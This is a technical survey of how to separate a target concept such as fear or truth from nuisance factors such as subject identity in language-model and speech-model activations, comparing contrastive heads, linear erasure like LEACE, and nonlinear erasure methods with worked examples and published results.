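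They tested that with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, CCS's accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to chance. In many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting point, the probe identified the added word perfectly. The simple methods based on variance and clustering also identified the word instead of the sentiment.

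A more realistic version inserted the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert. The probes then predicted whether Alice thought the review was positive rather than whether it was actually positive. In a third version, the prompt only described Alice's views in general terms, and almost half of the CCS probes learned to predict her opinion on the affected examples. A lie detector needs to avoid this confusion between a fact and a person's belief about it.

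Subtracting the means for "Yes" and "No" doesn't prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either. The paper proposes clustering the activations and normalising each cluster separately. According to Schouten and Bloem, this improved the accuracy of CCS in various settings. The method resembles subtracting subject means, but it doesn't require knowing the subjects.

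The criticism applies only partly to a contrastive head trained with labels, because labels protect against prominent features that are unrelated to the target, but not against features correlated with it. If "Banana" appears at random, about half of the positive pairs differ in whether they contain it, and the loss penalises a head that preserves it. But if frightened sentences mostly contain one word and calm sentences another, labels don't help, because the word predicts which sentence is the positive as well as fear does.

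### Class collapse

*Class collapse* is the loss of all variation within a target class. When Xue and colleagues minimise their supervised loss, every training example in a class gets the same vector. For the fear sentences, this removes the distinction between nurse and thief, as intended, but also the distinctions between mild unease and terror and between fear of a dog and fear of an exam. A researcher could not later read the intensity of fear from the head's output.

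A collapse on the training data doesn't guarantee a collapse on new data. Xue and colleagues prove, for linear models with many more dimensions than examples, that some heads with the lowest possible training loss still allow a linear classifier to identify subclasses almost perfectly on new examples. Among the heads with that loss, only the one with the smallest weights is guaranteed to lose the subclass information. Near-zero training loss is therefore poor evidence that a head has removed subject information. Checking for removal requires training a new probe to identify subjects from the head's output and testing it on separate sentences.

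The length of training also matters. Xue and colleagues trained an image network on photographs grouped into 20 broad classes and measured how well a linear classifier could recover 100 narrower ones. Accuracy on the narrow classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes did not fall. They conjecture that gradient descent favours simpler solutions and so gradually discards the narrower distinctions, but they have proved only parts of this.

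Their remedy is to add an unsupervised contrastive term, which pulls together altered copies of the same image. In a similar test, this raised accuracy on the narrow classes from 26.1% to 41.4%. For suppressing subject identity, the remedy is partly counterproductive, because a term that preserves whatever distinguishes one sentence from another also preserves who the sentence is about. Labelling several intensities of fear and treating each as its own class would preserve differences in intensity without favouring information about the subject.

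### Feature suppression

*Feature suppression* occurs when a model learns an easy feature at the expense of the wanted one. For unsupervised contrastive learning, Xue and colleagues prove that if the output has too few dimensions for every feature, the smallest-weight solution keeps the features that vary most across the data. It gives the target zero weight if the target is not among them. They tested this on images with an extra channel of random bits. On the version based on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, a wider network with a larger output raised accuracy from 23.5% to 57.4%.

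The target can disappear, however many dimensions the output has, if each example has its own distinctive irrelevant feature and the altered copies preserve that feature better than they preserve the target. Rewording sentences without changing who they are about creates a similar problem, because the subject stays the same while the strength of the fear may change with the choice of words.

Xue and colleagues conclude that the alterations should disrupt the easy irrelevant features. Pairing the frightened nurse with the frightened thief disrupts subject identity. Other easy features, such as the sentence template or the emotion word itself, remain a risk, so the pairs need to vary those too. Their proofs cover linear models and their experiments use images, so they support this advice for language-model activations only by analogy.

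### Overfitting to a few subjects

A head can also fit the training subjects and fail on others. In the four-point example, the head that drops the first coordinate has almost no loss on the nurse and the thief, but it fails on the surgeon with an offset of (0, 3), as the linear probe did. Its outputs for the frightened surgeon, the calm surgeon and the frightened nurse are all positive, so their pairwise cosine similarities are all 1. With the frightened surgeon as the anchor, the frightened nurse as the positive and the calm surgeon as the negative, the loss is log 2, the same as guessing.

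Activations with thousands of dimensions make the problem worse. Suppose a researcher has 500 sentences in 250 positive pairs, and their activations are vectors of 4,096 entries in general position. Then 249 independent directions satisfy wᵀSw = 0 exactly, even if the activations are pure noise. Using every possible pair within each state leaves only one, but as with Cover's result, such a direction exists for random labels too.

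Adding more pairs therefore can't replace adding more subjects. Twenty subjects with ten frightened sentences each yield 19,000 cross-subject pairs but only twenty offsets. Penalising large weights helps with noise, and choosing the stopping point on held-out subjects helps with both problems. A nonlinear head needs these precautions more than a linear one because it can fit a separate rule for each training subject.

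### Reading the layer before the head

In image models, researchers usually train the network and the projection head together, then discard the head and use the layer before it. Khosla and colleagues do this with a head that reduces 2,048 dimensions to 128. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) explains why the earlier layer often works better on other tasks.

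For a linear encoder followed by a linear head, training has been shown to balance the two layers, so both multiply a given feature by the same factor. A feature with a factor of 0.9 has a weight of 0.9 before the head and 0.81 after it, while a feature with a factor of 0.3 goes from 0.3 to 0.09. The ratio between the two weights grows from 3 to 9. The head's output is therefore more specialised for the training task, and the encoder's output represents features more equally. In a nonlinear network, a feature can have zero weight after the head and still be present before it.

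In a test of class collapse, a model was trained with a supervised contrastive objective on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100. A linear classifier then identified the 100 narrow classes with 36.0% accuracy from the layer before the head and 25.7% from the layer after it. On the broad classes, accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 53.6%. A fixed head that shrank successive dimensions by increasing amounts gave 30.2% on the narrow classes, compared with 21.8% with no head, which suggests that unequal weighting of dimensions explains much of the head's benefit. Strong weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, removed the benefit and could reverse it.

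The usual advice doesn't carry over directly to suppressing a nuisance. If the language model is frozen, the layer before the head is the original activation, with subject identity intact. If the head has several layers, its intermediate layers may retain more of the subject than its output does. A reading that shouldn't depend on the subject should therefore come from the head's output, and any test of leakage should use the same layer as the final application. An earlier layer is better for distinctions that training may have removed, such as the intensity of fear. If contrastive training also changes the model's weights, the layer before the head is no longer the original activation, and this theory applies more fully.

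### Separating factors without concept labels

To label pairs for fear and subject, a researcher must know both factors in advance. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a way to look for the factors that determine a model's behaviour, using only inputs grouped by the behaviour they lead to.

In the main example, a language model reads a biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose it usually answers yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones, but its answer for medium-income occupations depends on the person's gender. Its behaviour then falls into four groups (high-income, low-income, medium-income men and medium-income women), explained by two factors, occupation and gender. Changing only the gender moves a biography from one medium-income group to the other, and changing only the occupation moves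 it from the high-income group to the low-income group.

The method assumes that every factor has some pair of groups like this, where changing that factor alone is enough. It trains a small map from the activations to a few coordinates with two objectives:

1. A linear predictor must be able to identify the behaviour group from the coordinates.
2. For each pair of groups, the method learns a shift along one coordinate. It samples inputs from both groups, finds the two that best fit the shift, and reduces the squared error between them. The shifts together must cover every coordinate.

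If the assumptions hold, Goyal and colleagues prove that the coordinates match the true factors up to their order and scale.

They tested this on real biographies with simulated answers, scoring how well each coordinate captured a single factor (1 is perfect). With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.86. Without the second objective, it scored 0.05, although the coordinates still contained most of the information about the factors. Sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into thousands of rarely active features, scored at most 0.76, even when the researchers used the true factors to select the best features.

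The simulated answers were designed to satisfy the method's central assumption, so the scores show how well the method works when that assumption is true. In a case study of when Llama refuses requests, the true factors were unknown, so the researchers plotted three kinds of prompt and interpreted the two coordinates as harmfulness and topic. This is much weaker evidence than a comparison with known factors. In the fear example, the method would be useful only if both fear and subject identity affected the model's behaviour. The method would not assign a coordinate to a factor that had no effect on the behaviour groups, even if that factor dominated the activations.

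## When linear removal is not enough

Linear methods can fail for three reasons. The direction of fear may depend on the subject, the activations may encode the subject in a form that linear maps miss, or fear and subject may be correlated in the texts. A nonlinear map can help with the first two, but no map can fully separate two factors that depend on each other.

### When fear points in opposite directions

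The formula for the fear grid gives the earlier four points when the shared direction a is zero, c_s is (1, 0) for the nurse and (−1, 0) for the thief, and the offsets are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Fear moves the nurse right and the thief left, so a linear probe can work for either subject but not for both.

Adding dimensions or subjects wouldn't help. A shared probe with weights w works only if w·(a + c_s) is positive for every subject. The c_s average to zero, so averaging over the subjects gives w·a > 0, which is impossible if a is zero.

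Erasing the subject makes fear harder to read. Subtracting each subject's mean moves the frightened nurse and the calm thief to the same point, (1, 0), and the other two sentences to (−1, 0). LEACE, the linear eraser, does the same. A nonlinear probe could read fear from the original four points, but after the edit no probe can unless it is given the subject's label.

Most interactions are probably milder. If two subjects' fear directions are equally long and at right angles, a probe along one can't detect the other subject's fear. A probe along their average can detect both, with about 71% of the separation that a probe along each subject's own direction would have. For k such directions, all at right angles to each other, the figure is 1/√k, or 10% for 100 subjects.

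The two-subject case resembles a result from Sofroniew and colleagues, who found nearly perpendicular emotion directions for the current speaker and the other speaker in a dialogue. A probe along the average of those directions could detect that a speaker is afraid, but not which one.

### Truth and negation

Statements and their negations may be a real case of interaction. The target is truth, and the factor that might change the direction of truth is *polarity*, whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Schouten and Bloem report replicating a 2024 finding by Bürger and colleagues that truth and polarity share a subspace of the activations.

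A two-dimensional example shows how this could mislead a probe. Suppose that truth moves the activation by +1 along the first axis in all statements, and along the second axis by +2 in affirmative statements and −2 in negated ones.

| Statement | Activation | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
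| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The difference of means on affirmative statements gives weights proportional to (1, 2), which misclassify every negated statement. Adding negated statements to the training data gives weights along (1, 0), which work for both kinds. The two-dimensional subspace therefore contains a shared readout, but training on affirmative statements alone did not find it.

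This failure requires more than a shared subspace. If a is the part of the truth direction that affirmative and negated statements share, and c is the part that reverses under negation, a probe along a + c gives true negated statements a score of |a|² − |c|², so it fails only if c is longer than a.

### Binding fear to the person who feels it

There is a theoretical reason to expect interactions. Zhang and McCoy propose that language models use *tensor-product representations*, which combine each piece of content, called a *filler*, with a vector for its *role*. The combination f ⊗ r contains every entry of the filler f multiplied by every entry of the role r. The activation is then

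**h = W·vec(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + k**

where vec writes the products as one long vector, W is a fixed matrix and k is a constant vector. Unlike a plain sum of concepts, this formula keeps track of who fears whom.

Multiplying the sum of products by a vector u_j recovers the filler in role j if u_j·r_j = 1 and u_j·rᵢ = 0 for every other role i. This step, called *unbinding*, is linear, which would explain why linear probes work. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

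Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to their sentences about occupations, with words as fillers and subject, verb and object as roles. It explained over 60% of the variance in activations from three language models and over 90% in three embedding models.

They did not test whether models bind emotions to people, but the formula implies what would happen. Suppose that the state is the filler and the person feeling it is the role, and let d be half the difference between the fillers for "afraid" and "calm". Then

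**a + c_s = W·vec(d ⊗ r_s)**

The shared direction a comes from the average role vector, and c_s comes from the difference between r_s and that average. If W preserves all of this information, the c_s are all zero only when every person has the same role vector, and then the products cannot encode who is afraid. Binding fear to a person therefore produces an interaction.

However, binding need not produce the extreme case. Linearly independent role vectors cannot average to zero, so a shared direction remains. For the fear directions to be opposite, the thief's role vector would have to be the negative of the nurse's, which would also make unbinding impossible.

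For "The nurse was afraid", a model could instead store "nurse" in one grammatical role and "afraid" in another. The two products would add, and c_s would be zero. This might explain why Sofroniew and colleagues found little difference between named characters but a large difference between speaker roles. Sentences about two people in different states would be a better test, because the model would have to record who feels what.

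### Remedies for an interaction

| Remedy | When it can work | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Wider subspace with one linear probe | Some direction has the right sign for every subject. | Training data that cover the different kinds of subject |
| One probe per subject | Fear changes each subject's activation enough to detect. | Both states for every subject, and the subject's label at the time of reading |
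| Nonlinear head | The subjects follow a common rule that the head can learn. | Enough subjects to learn the rule and test it on new ones |

A linear probe on a wider subspace is still a linear probe on the original activation, so it cannot work when a is zero. Limiting the probe to a few directions can reduce overfitting, and it takes much less compute than training a head.

Separate probes for each subject can handle opposite directions, but they don't extend to a new subject. They also depend on identifying the subject correctly. If a classifier chooses the probe and picks the wrong subject 5% of the time, the fear reading will be wrong in those cases even if both fear probes are perfect.

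A nonlinear head can handle opposite directions by multiplying the coordinates, as shown earlier. This doesn't require a large network or a contrastive loss. A researcher could reduce the activation to 20 coordinates, compute their 210 pairwise products, including squares, and fit logistic regression to those. This works for a new subject only if the sign of the second coordinate correctly indicates which way fear points.

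An interaction is therefore a reason to try a nonlinear map, but not in itself a reason to train that map contrastively.

### Nonlinear traces of the subject

Even if fear has a shared direction, linear erasure can leave the subject readable to a nonlinear probe. Suppose one coordinate of the erased activations is −2 or 2 for the nurse and −1 or 1 for the thief, with both signs equally common. Both averages are zero, so a linear probe can't reduce its loss by using that coordinate. But the square of that coordinate is 4 for the nurse and 1 for the thief, so a probe that can compute squares identifies the subject every time.

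The guarantee for linear erasure covers the loss but doesn't fully cover accuracy. In this example, a threshold of 1.5 on the coordinate still identifies the subject in three of the four cases.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) measured such traces in 13 language models for three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Averaged over the 39 combinations of model and concept, a neural network newly trained after LEACE identified the erased concept 18.6 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common value. How much remained depended on the concept, and linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy.

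Whether these nonlinear traces matter depends on what uses the activations next. They can affect a neural-network classifier or the later layers of a language model. They can also affect a similarity search, because distances depend on how widely each subject's activations spread as well as on their averages. They also matter if the purpose is privacy and someone may try to recover the subject.

Differences between subjects that remain after linear erasure matter much less to a linear fear probe. Linear erasure makes the probe's average score the same for every subject on the data used to compute the erasure map. One subject's scores may still vary more than another's and lead to more errors, but the researcher can measure this directly without training a nonlinear eraser.

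### Why early adversarial removal left information behind

*Adversarial training* was an early way to remove nonlinear traces of a nuisance factor. One network produces the representation, and a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the nuisance factor from it. The first network learns to make the adversary fail while keeping the information needed for its main task.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed on text data that adversarial training could leave demographic attributes recoverable. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) summarizes the finding as showing that a classifier trained after the removal may still predict the attribute. The representation is trained only to keep one adversary from predicting the attribute, and a new classifier may find a different pattern.

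For this reason, Avitan and colleagues, whose team includes Elazar and Goldberg, measure leakage with a fresh probe trained after the edit.

### Penalizing every form of dependence

Two newer methods avoid the adversary by penalizing the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. Unlike the condition for linear guardedness, HSIC also accounts for covariance between the label and smooth functions of the activations, so it would detect the squared coordinate in the example above.

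To estimate HSIC from n sentences, one computes

**HSIC = (1/n²)·trace(KHLH)**

- K contains the similarity between every pair of edited activations.
- L contains the similarity between every pair of labels.
- H subtracts averages.
- The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

With a suitable similarity function, such as a Gaussian one, the true HSIC is zero only if the activations and the label are independent. In that case, no probe of any kind can predict the label from the activations better than guessing.

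Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use this measure to train a series of encoders, which are networks that map one vector to another. Each encoder lowers the HSIC between its output and the nuisance label. To preserve other information, it is also trained to keep the HSIC high between its output and the original activation, its own input and, if available, the target label. Between encoders, a closed-form step selects functions of the output that have zero covariance with the nuisance and high covariance with the information to be kept.

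Akbari and colleagues point out that older kernel methods solve an easier problem. Those methods map activations to nonlinear features and then erase the nuisance factor linearly from those features, so a probe that is nonlinear in the features may still recover it.

Simai and colleagues use the same penalty but preserve information in a different way. Their *conditional autoencoder* has an encoder that turns the activation x into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder D that rebuilds the activation from z and the subject's label s. The loss is

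**L = ‖x − D(z, s)‖² + λ·HSIC(z, s)**

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the decoder receives the subject's label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it.

The method's guarantee rests on an identity that holds whenever z is independent of s:

**I(x; z) = H(x | s) − H(x | z, s)**

The left side is the information the code carries about the activation. H(x | s) is the uncertainty about the activation once the subject is known, which depends only on the data. H(x | z, s) is the uncertainty that remains when the code is also known. Perfect reconstruction makes this last term zero, so the code then carries as much information about the activation as any code independent of the subject can.

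The proof also assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the subject, and it doesn't show that training reaches the ideal solution. The same caution applies to Obliviator, which minimizes an estimate of HSIC computed from limited data.

### A problem with codes that keep everything

Even a perfect conditional autoencoder may not make fear readable from its code. In the earlier four-point example, fear moves the nurse right and the thief left. The code z = x₁ is 1 for the frightened nurse and the calm thief, and −1 for the other two sentences. This code is independent of the subject, and a decoder given the subject's label can rebuild all four points exactly, but the code alone contains no information about fear.

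The code z = x₁x₂ is 1 for both frightened sentences and −1 for both calm ones. It also allows perfect reconstruction and is independent of the subject, so the objective doesn't favour the useful code over the useless one.

Simai and colleagues prove a theorem about *steering*, which means decoding an activation with a different subject label. They exclude this ambiguity by assuming that no relabelling of the remaining content leaves all its probabilities unchanged. A grid with equal numbers of afraid and calm sentences violates this assumption, because swapping the two labels leaves the probabilities the same. If 40% of the sentences about each subject were afraid, x₁ would be 1 for 40% of the nurse's sentences and 60% of the thief's, so it would no longer be independent of the subject.

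Labels for fear remove the ambiguity more directly. A contrastive pair of sentences about the frightened nurse and the frightened thief specifies that the two should match. An ordinary classifier trained on both subjects gets the same information from its labels.

### Editing along the natural variation of activations

MANCE doesn't penalize dependence. It edits each activation repeatedly, in three steps:

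1. Train a neural network to predict the nuisance, and compute the direction in which a small change to the activation would most affect the prediction.
2. Find the nearest unedited activations, and keep only the part of that direction that lies along their main directions of variation.
3. Reduce the activation's component along the result, with a limit based on the distance to those neighbours.

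The procedure trains a new network every eight rounds to detect remaining traces of the nuisance factor. It relies on the hypothesis that natural activations occupy a small, structured region and that edits within this region damage other content less.

A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then removes up to two directions in which the variances of the two groups differ most. This preparation would handle the example of the nurse at −2 or 2 and the thief at −1 or 1.

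Avitan and colleagues tested the hypothesis by running MANCE++ without the restriction to natural directions. Where profession or another control concept lost at most 5 points of accuracy, leakage averaged 10.0 points above guessing without the restriction and 0.0 with it. These averages cover 32 and 38 of the 39 combinations, respectively, because the edits exceeded the 5-point limit in the rest. The result favours the restriction, but MANCE has no formal guarantee, and Avitan and colleagues describe both leakage and damage as measurements with particular probes.

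### Gender and profession in short biographies

All three methods have been tested on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Gender is the nuisance factor and profession is the target. In the version Simai and colleagues used, the more common gender accounts for 53.7% of the biographies.

Akbari and colleagues found that after applying the best earlier nonlinear erasure method they tested, gender could still be predicted from BERT's activations about 8 points better than chance. The gap was 14 points when BERT had been fine-tuned to predict profession. Obliviator reduced gender prediction to near chance in both cases, but it also lowered profession accuracy.

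Simai and colleagues compared that drawback with their own method's at similar levels of leakage. The ranges for Obliviator include versions that used profession labels and versions that didn't, while the autoencoder used none.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% | 80.5% |
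| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% | not reported |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76.3% | 50–70% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% | 83.4% |

The autoencoder preserved more information about profession in every model. Its small loss of that information on Llama is less impressive because gender could still be predicted about 9 points better than by guessing.

Avitan and colleagues set a limit on the loss of profession accuracy and measured how much gender information remained. With a limit of 1 point, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of 13 models. With a limit of 5 points, it did so in 12. Obliviator did not reduce it to chance in any model under either limit, which is consistent with the larger losses in the table.

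These figures do not show whether MANCE++ or the autoencoder is better. The autoencoder was tested with a probe that had five hidden layers, and its leakage score was the highest from three training runs. MANCE++ was tested with a smaller network, trained on 7,200 examples, that could miss weaker traces.

Avitan and colleagues also chose the best editing round on the same test data they used to report results, which probably makes the iterative methods look somewhat better than they are. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1 percentage point, twice the margin within which they counted accuracy as chance.

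### How close to chance is close enough

Different probes can give different estimates of how much nuisance information remains. In tweets where dialect was the nuisance, Simai and colleagues found that a neural network identified the dialect from the autoencoder's code with 52.9% accuracy, while a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each item like the items closest to it, reached 57.3%. Guessing would give 50.1%. The difference between the probes would matter for a similarity search, which also uses distances.

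They also tested the code's independence without a probe, using a permutation test that repeatedly shuffles the labels and checks whether the HSIC with the real labels is unusually large. The test detected no dependence in any of 20 groups of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets per group, it detected dependence in 13 of 20, when only about one would be expected by chance, so the code still contained weak traces of the labels.

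The form of the output may matter as much as the leakage. MANCE returns a vector of the original size, so later layers can take it as input. Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions, and the autoencoder's code has 512 dimensions.

A decoder can return the code to the activation's original size, but the result may not be a usable activation. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final-layer activation of Qwen2.5-7B with the decoder's output at every step of text generation, perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding without changing the concept caused similar damage, so the problem was reconstruction error. Adding only the difference between two decoded versions to the original activation worked much better, but this steers the model and leaves most of the activation unedited.

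### What these methods imply for contrastive training

Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder penalize dependence on the nuisance label, and MANCE follows a network trained to predict that label. None of the three methods is contrastive. A contrastive objective that pairs the frightened nurse with the frightened thief uses the target label rather than the nuisance label.

Their results support one premise of the case for contrastive training, that a trained nonlinear map can remove traces a linear map leaves behind. They don't show that a contrastive loss would remove those traces, or that removing them makes the target easier to predict. On the biographies, neural-network probes predict profession better from the unedited activations than from the autoencoder's code.

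### When target and nuisance depend on each other

When the nuisance factor is correlated with the target factor, no training method can remove the nuisance factor completely and still allow a perfect reading of the target. For example, if the nurse is afraid more often than the thief, a perfect reading of fear is correlated with the subject. But if the edited activations are fully independent of the subject, so is anything computed from them, including any reading of fear.

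The earlier correlated dataset shows how large the loss can be. Half of its sentences are about the nurse, who is afraid in 90% of them, and half are about the thief, who is afraid in 10%. A reading independent of the subject has to label the same share p of each subject's sentences as afraid. If p is between 0.1 and 0.9, it mislabels at least 0.9 − p of the nurse's sentences and at least p − 0.1 of the thief's, so the average error is at least 40%. The error is no lower for p outside that range.

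The best possible accuracy is therefore 60%, compared with 90% from guessing fear from the subject alone. In general, with equal numbers of sentences about two subjects, this maximum is 1 minus half the difference between their rates of fear.

Simai and colleagues simulated growing dependence. They generated three independent random numbers, U₀, U₁ and U₂, to represent the content to keep. To set the nuisance, they computed a fourth number,

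**q = αU₀ + √(1 − α²)·ε**

where ε is random noise, and divided its values into four equally large groups. At α = 0, the group is unrelated to the content. At α = 1, U₀ completely determines it. A fixed nonlinear function combined the content and the group into vectors of 16 numbers, and the researchers trained a new autoencoder on 6,000 of these vectors for each of nine values of α.

A neural-network probe could not identify the group better than chance at any level of dependence. U₁ and U₂ remained almost perfectly recoverable throughout, while U₀ became gradually harder to recover. Even at α = 1, the code can contain information about where U₀ lies within its group, but not about which group that is.

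Steering also became less accurate. The researchers decoded each code with a different group and compared the result with the correct vector, which they could compute because they had designed the data. The squared error rose from 0.011 at α = 0 to 0.056 at α = 0.5 and 0.206 at α = 1. Leaving the vector unchanged gave an error of about 1.5. It is encouraging that accuracy fell gradually, but the simulation has only three content variables, and only one depends on the nuisance.

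Akbari and colleagues found a similar result with real text. They varied how often each dialect appeared among happy and sad tweets, and erasing dialect hurt sentiment classification more as the imbalance grew. They attribute this to biased estimates of HSIC, but the dependence between dialect and sentiment would reduce accuracy even with perfect estimates. For example, if happy and sad tweets are equally common and 80% of the happy ones but only 20% of the sad ones use one dialect, sentiment predictions that are independent of dialect can be at most 70% accurate.

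In some cases the limit comes only from how the researcher collected the data. For the fear sentences, balancing the grid raises the limit to 100%, but balancing isn't possible when some combinations don't exist, such as a newborn afraid of an exam. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from DeepSeek's activations using profession labels reduced profession accuracy only slightly, and argue that much of the loss in other models reflects what those models learned.

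A contrastive head trained on cross-subject pairs avoids the loss of accuracy because it isn't trained to make its output fully independent of the subject. In the correlated dataset, someone could still guess the subject from a perfect head's output with 90% accuracy, as with TC-LEACE, because fear predicts the subject.

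## Trained and untrained removal compared

No published experiment appears to compare a contrastive head with linear erasure on language-model activations where the nuisance is subject identity. The evidence comes from related fields, where the nuisance is a speaker's voice, the language of a text, an author's dialect or gender, or the background of a photograph.

The closest work on a language model's own activations removes information about the input's language. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) applies LEACE, a linear erasure method, to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. It takes the remaining space to be language-independent and aligns different languages within it. Linear erasure is the first step of this method rather than an alternative to it.

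### Speaker identity in speech

A speech model's representations encode both the sounds someone makes and the voice that makes them. For transcription, the voice is a nuisance, much as the subject is in the fear sentences. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *ContentVec*, tried to remove it by changing how HuBERT learns. HuBERT is a speech model that trains by predicting labels for hidden stretches of audio. They made three changes:

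1. They converted every training recording to the same voice, ran HuBERT on the results and grouped its outputs into 100 clusters. The new model had to predict these clusters.
2. They made two copies of each recording and randomly altered the voice in each, mainly by scaling its pitch and resonant frequencies. A contrastive loss pulled together the vectors for the same moment in the two copies and pushed away those for other moments in the same recording.
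3. They gave the part of the network that predicts the clusters a separate description of the speaker, so the representation didn't have to supply it.

The contrastive loss uses the kind of pairs that would suppress the subject in the fear example. The positive has the anchor's content in a different voice, and the negatives have different content in the anchor's voice.

The main baseline was a HuBERT model with the same extra round of training but none of the three changes. One test measured how often a speech sound lies closer to a different sound than to another example of itself. ContentVec reduced this error rate from 6.01% to 5.13% within one speaker's recordings and from 7.20% to 6.32% across speakers. The word error rate in speech recognition fell from 6.5% to 5.7%. Speaker identification became up to 36% less accurate.

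Qian and colleagues also acknowledge a slight loss of content, and the score for finding a spoken phrase in a set of recordings fell from 0.0891 to 0.0590. Accents became harder to classify, which is a loss only for someone who wants to study them.

Removing both the altered copies and the contrastive loss raised errors across speakers from 6.32% to 6.93%. Removing either of the other two changes had a similar effect. The first comparison doesn't isolate the contrastive loss, because the model also uses the altered copies when it predicts the clusters. The copies may matter more than the loss, since errors rose only to 6.36% when the contrastive loss had a tenth of its usual weight. A version with altered copies and no contrastive loss would separate their effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

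In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) improved the same kind of score without retraining anything. They studied two sizes of contrastive predictive coding (CPC), the method that introduced InfoNCE, and APC, which has no contrastive loss. For each model, they averaged the vectors for each speaker and for each phone, then found the main directions along which each set of averages varied. In the larger CPC model, the top 20 speaker directions had an average similarity of only 0.13 with the closest phone direction. Speakers also accounted for much less of the variation than phones did, which matches the encoding probe's result for wav2vec2.

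If speaker and phone information lie in nearly orthogonal directions, projecting out the speaker directions should remove little phone information. The table shows the larger CPC model's results on recordings of 40 speakers, where guessing would identify the speaker 2.5% of the time.

| Treatment | Speaker identified | Sound errors across speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 4.11% |
| Subtract each speaker's mean | 23.9% | 3.97% |
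| Project out directions from the same speakers | 17.7% | 3.77% |
| Subtract each recording's mean | 31.0% | 4.03% |
| Project out directions from 251 other speakers | 34.5% | 3.80% |

When Liu and colleagues removed directions computed from the same 40 speakers, the error rate for classifying phones barely changed (25.2% before and 25.4% after). Removing directions computed from other speakers improved sound discrimination almost as much, but a linear classifier could still identify about a third of the new voices. Removing more than about 50 of these directions hardly reduced speaker identification further and began to increase sound errors, probably because the later directions were specific to the training speakers.

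On another 40 new speakers, projection reduced sound errors across speakers by about 5% for the larger CPC model and for APC, and by about 15% for the smaller CPC model. ContentVec reduced them by about 12%. These figures come from different models, so we can't use them to rank the methods, but they show that projection can produce gains of a similar size. Qian and colleagues did not try projection on HuBERT.

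CPC's training may have made the projection easier. Both CPC models were trained with negatives from the same speaker as the anchor, so speaker information could not help identify the positive. However, APC showed a similar pattern without a contrastive loss, so the near-right angles don't seem to depend on one.

*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024), a follow-up on more speech models, supports the link between how orthogonal the speaker and phonetic directions are and how easily phones can be decoded. It also suggests that isotropy, or how evenly the phones spread over their own directions, may matter more. Projecting out the speaker would do little to even out that spread. Whitening might, and it doesn't require training either.

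### One voice in several languages

*LASE* (Menta, 2026) reverses the problem by keeping the voice and suppressing the language. It aims to recognise the same voice in English, Hindi, Telugu or Tamil. Its design is close to a contrastive head for the fear sentences. It trains a two-layer network on top of a frozen speech model, WavLM, using a supervised contrastive loss that pulls together clips of the same voice in any language. An adversary also discourages the network from encoding the language.

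Menta trained the head on 1,118 synthetic clips in eight voices. To measure the effect of language, he paired clips of the same voice and compared the typical cosine similarity of same-language pairs with that of different-language pairs. A gap of zero between the two means that language makes no difference.

| Encoder | Gap, training voices with new sentences | Gap, new voices |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM, already tuned to recognise speakers | 0.083 | 0.006 |
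| ECAPA-TDNN, a standard speaker encoder | 0.107 | 0.044 |
| ECAPA-TDNN with LASE's training | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| LASE | 0.013 | 0.026 |

On new voices, LASE's gap was larger than the ready-made WavLM encoder's, although its 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.08. Similarities can spread differently in each encoder, so it helps to divide the gap by the difference between the typical same-voice and different-voice similarities. This gives about 7% for LASE and 4% for the ready-made encoder.

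The new voices had Indian accents, and Menta attributes the ready-made encoder's small gap to sounds that Indian English shares with the other three languages. The test may also favour that encoder, because Menta used it to discard clips whose voice had drifted. LASE separated different voices better than the ready-made encoder did. Because there was almost no gap to close, the new voices are a poor test of whether LASE's training removes the language, and they give little evidence that it does.

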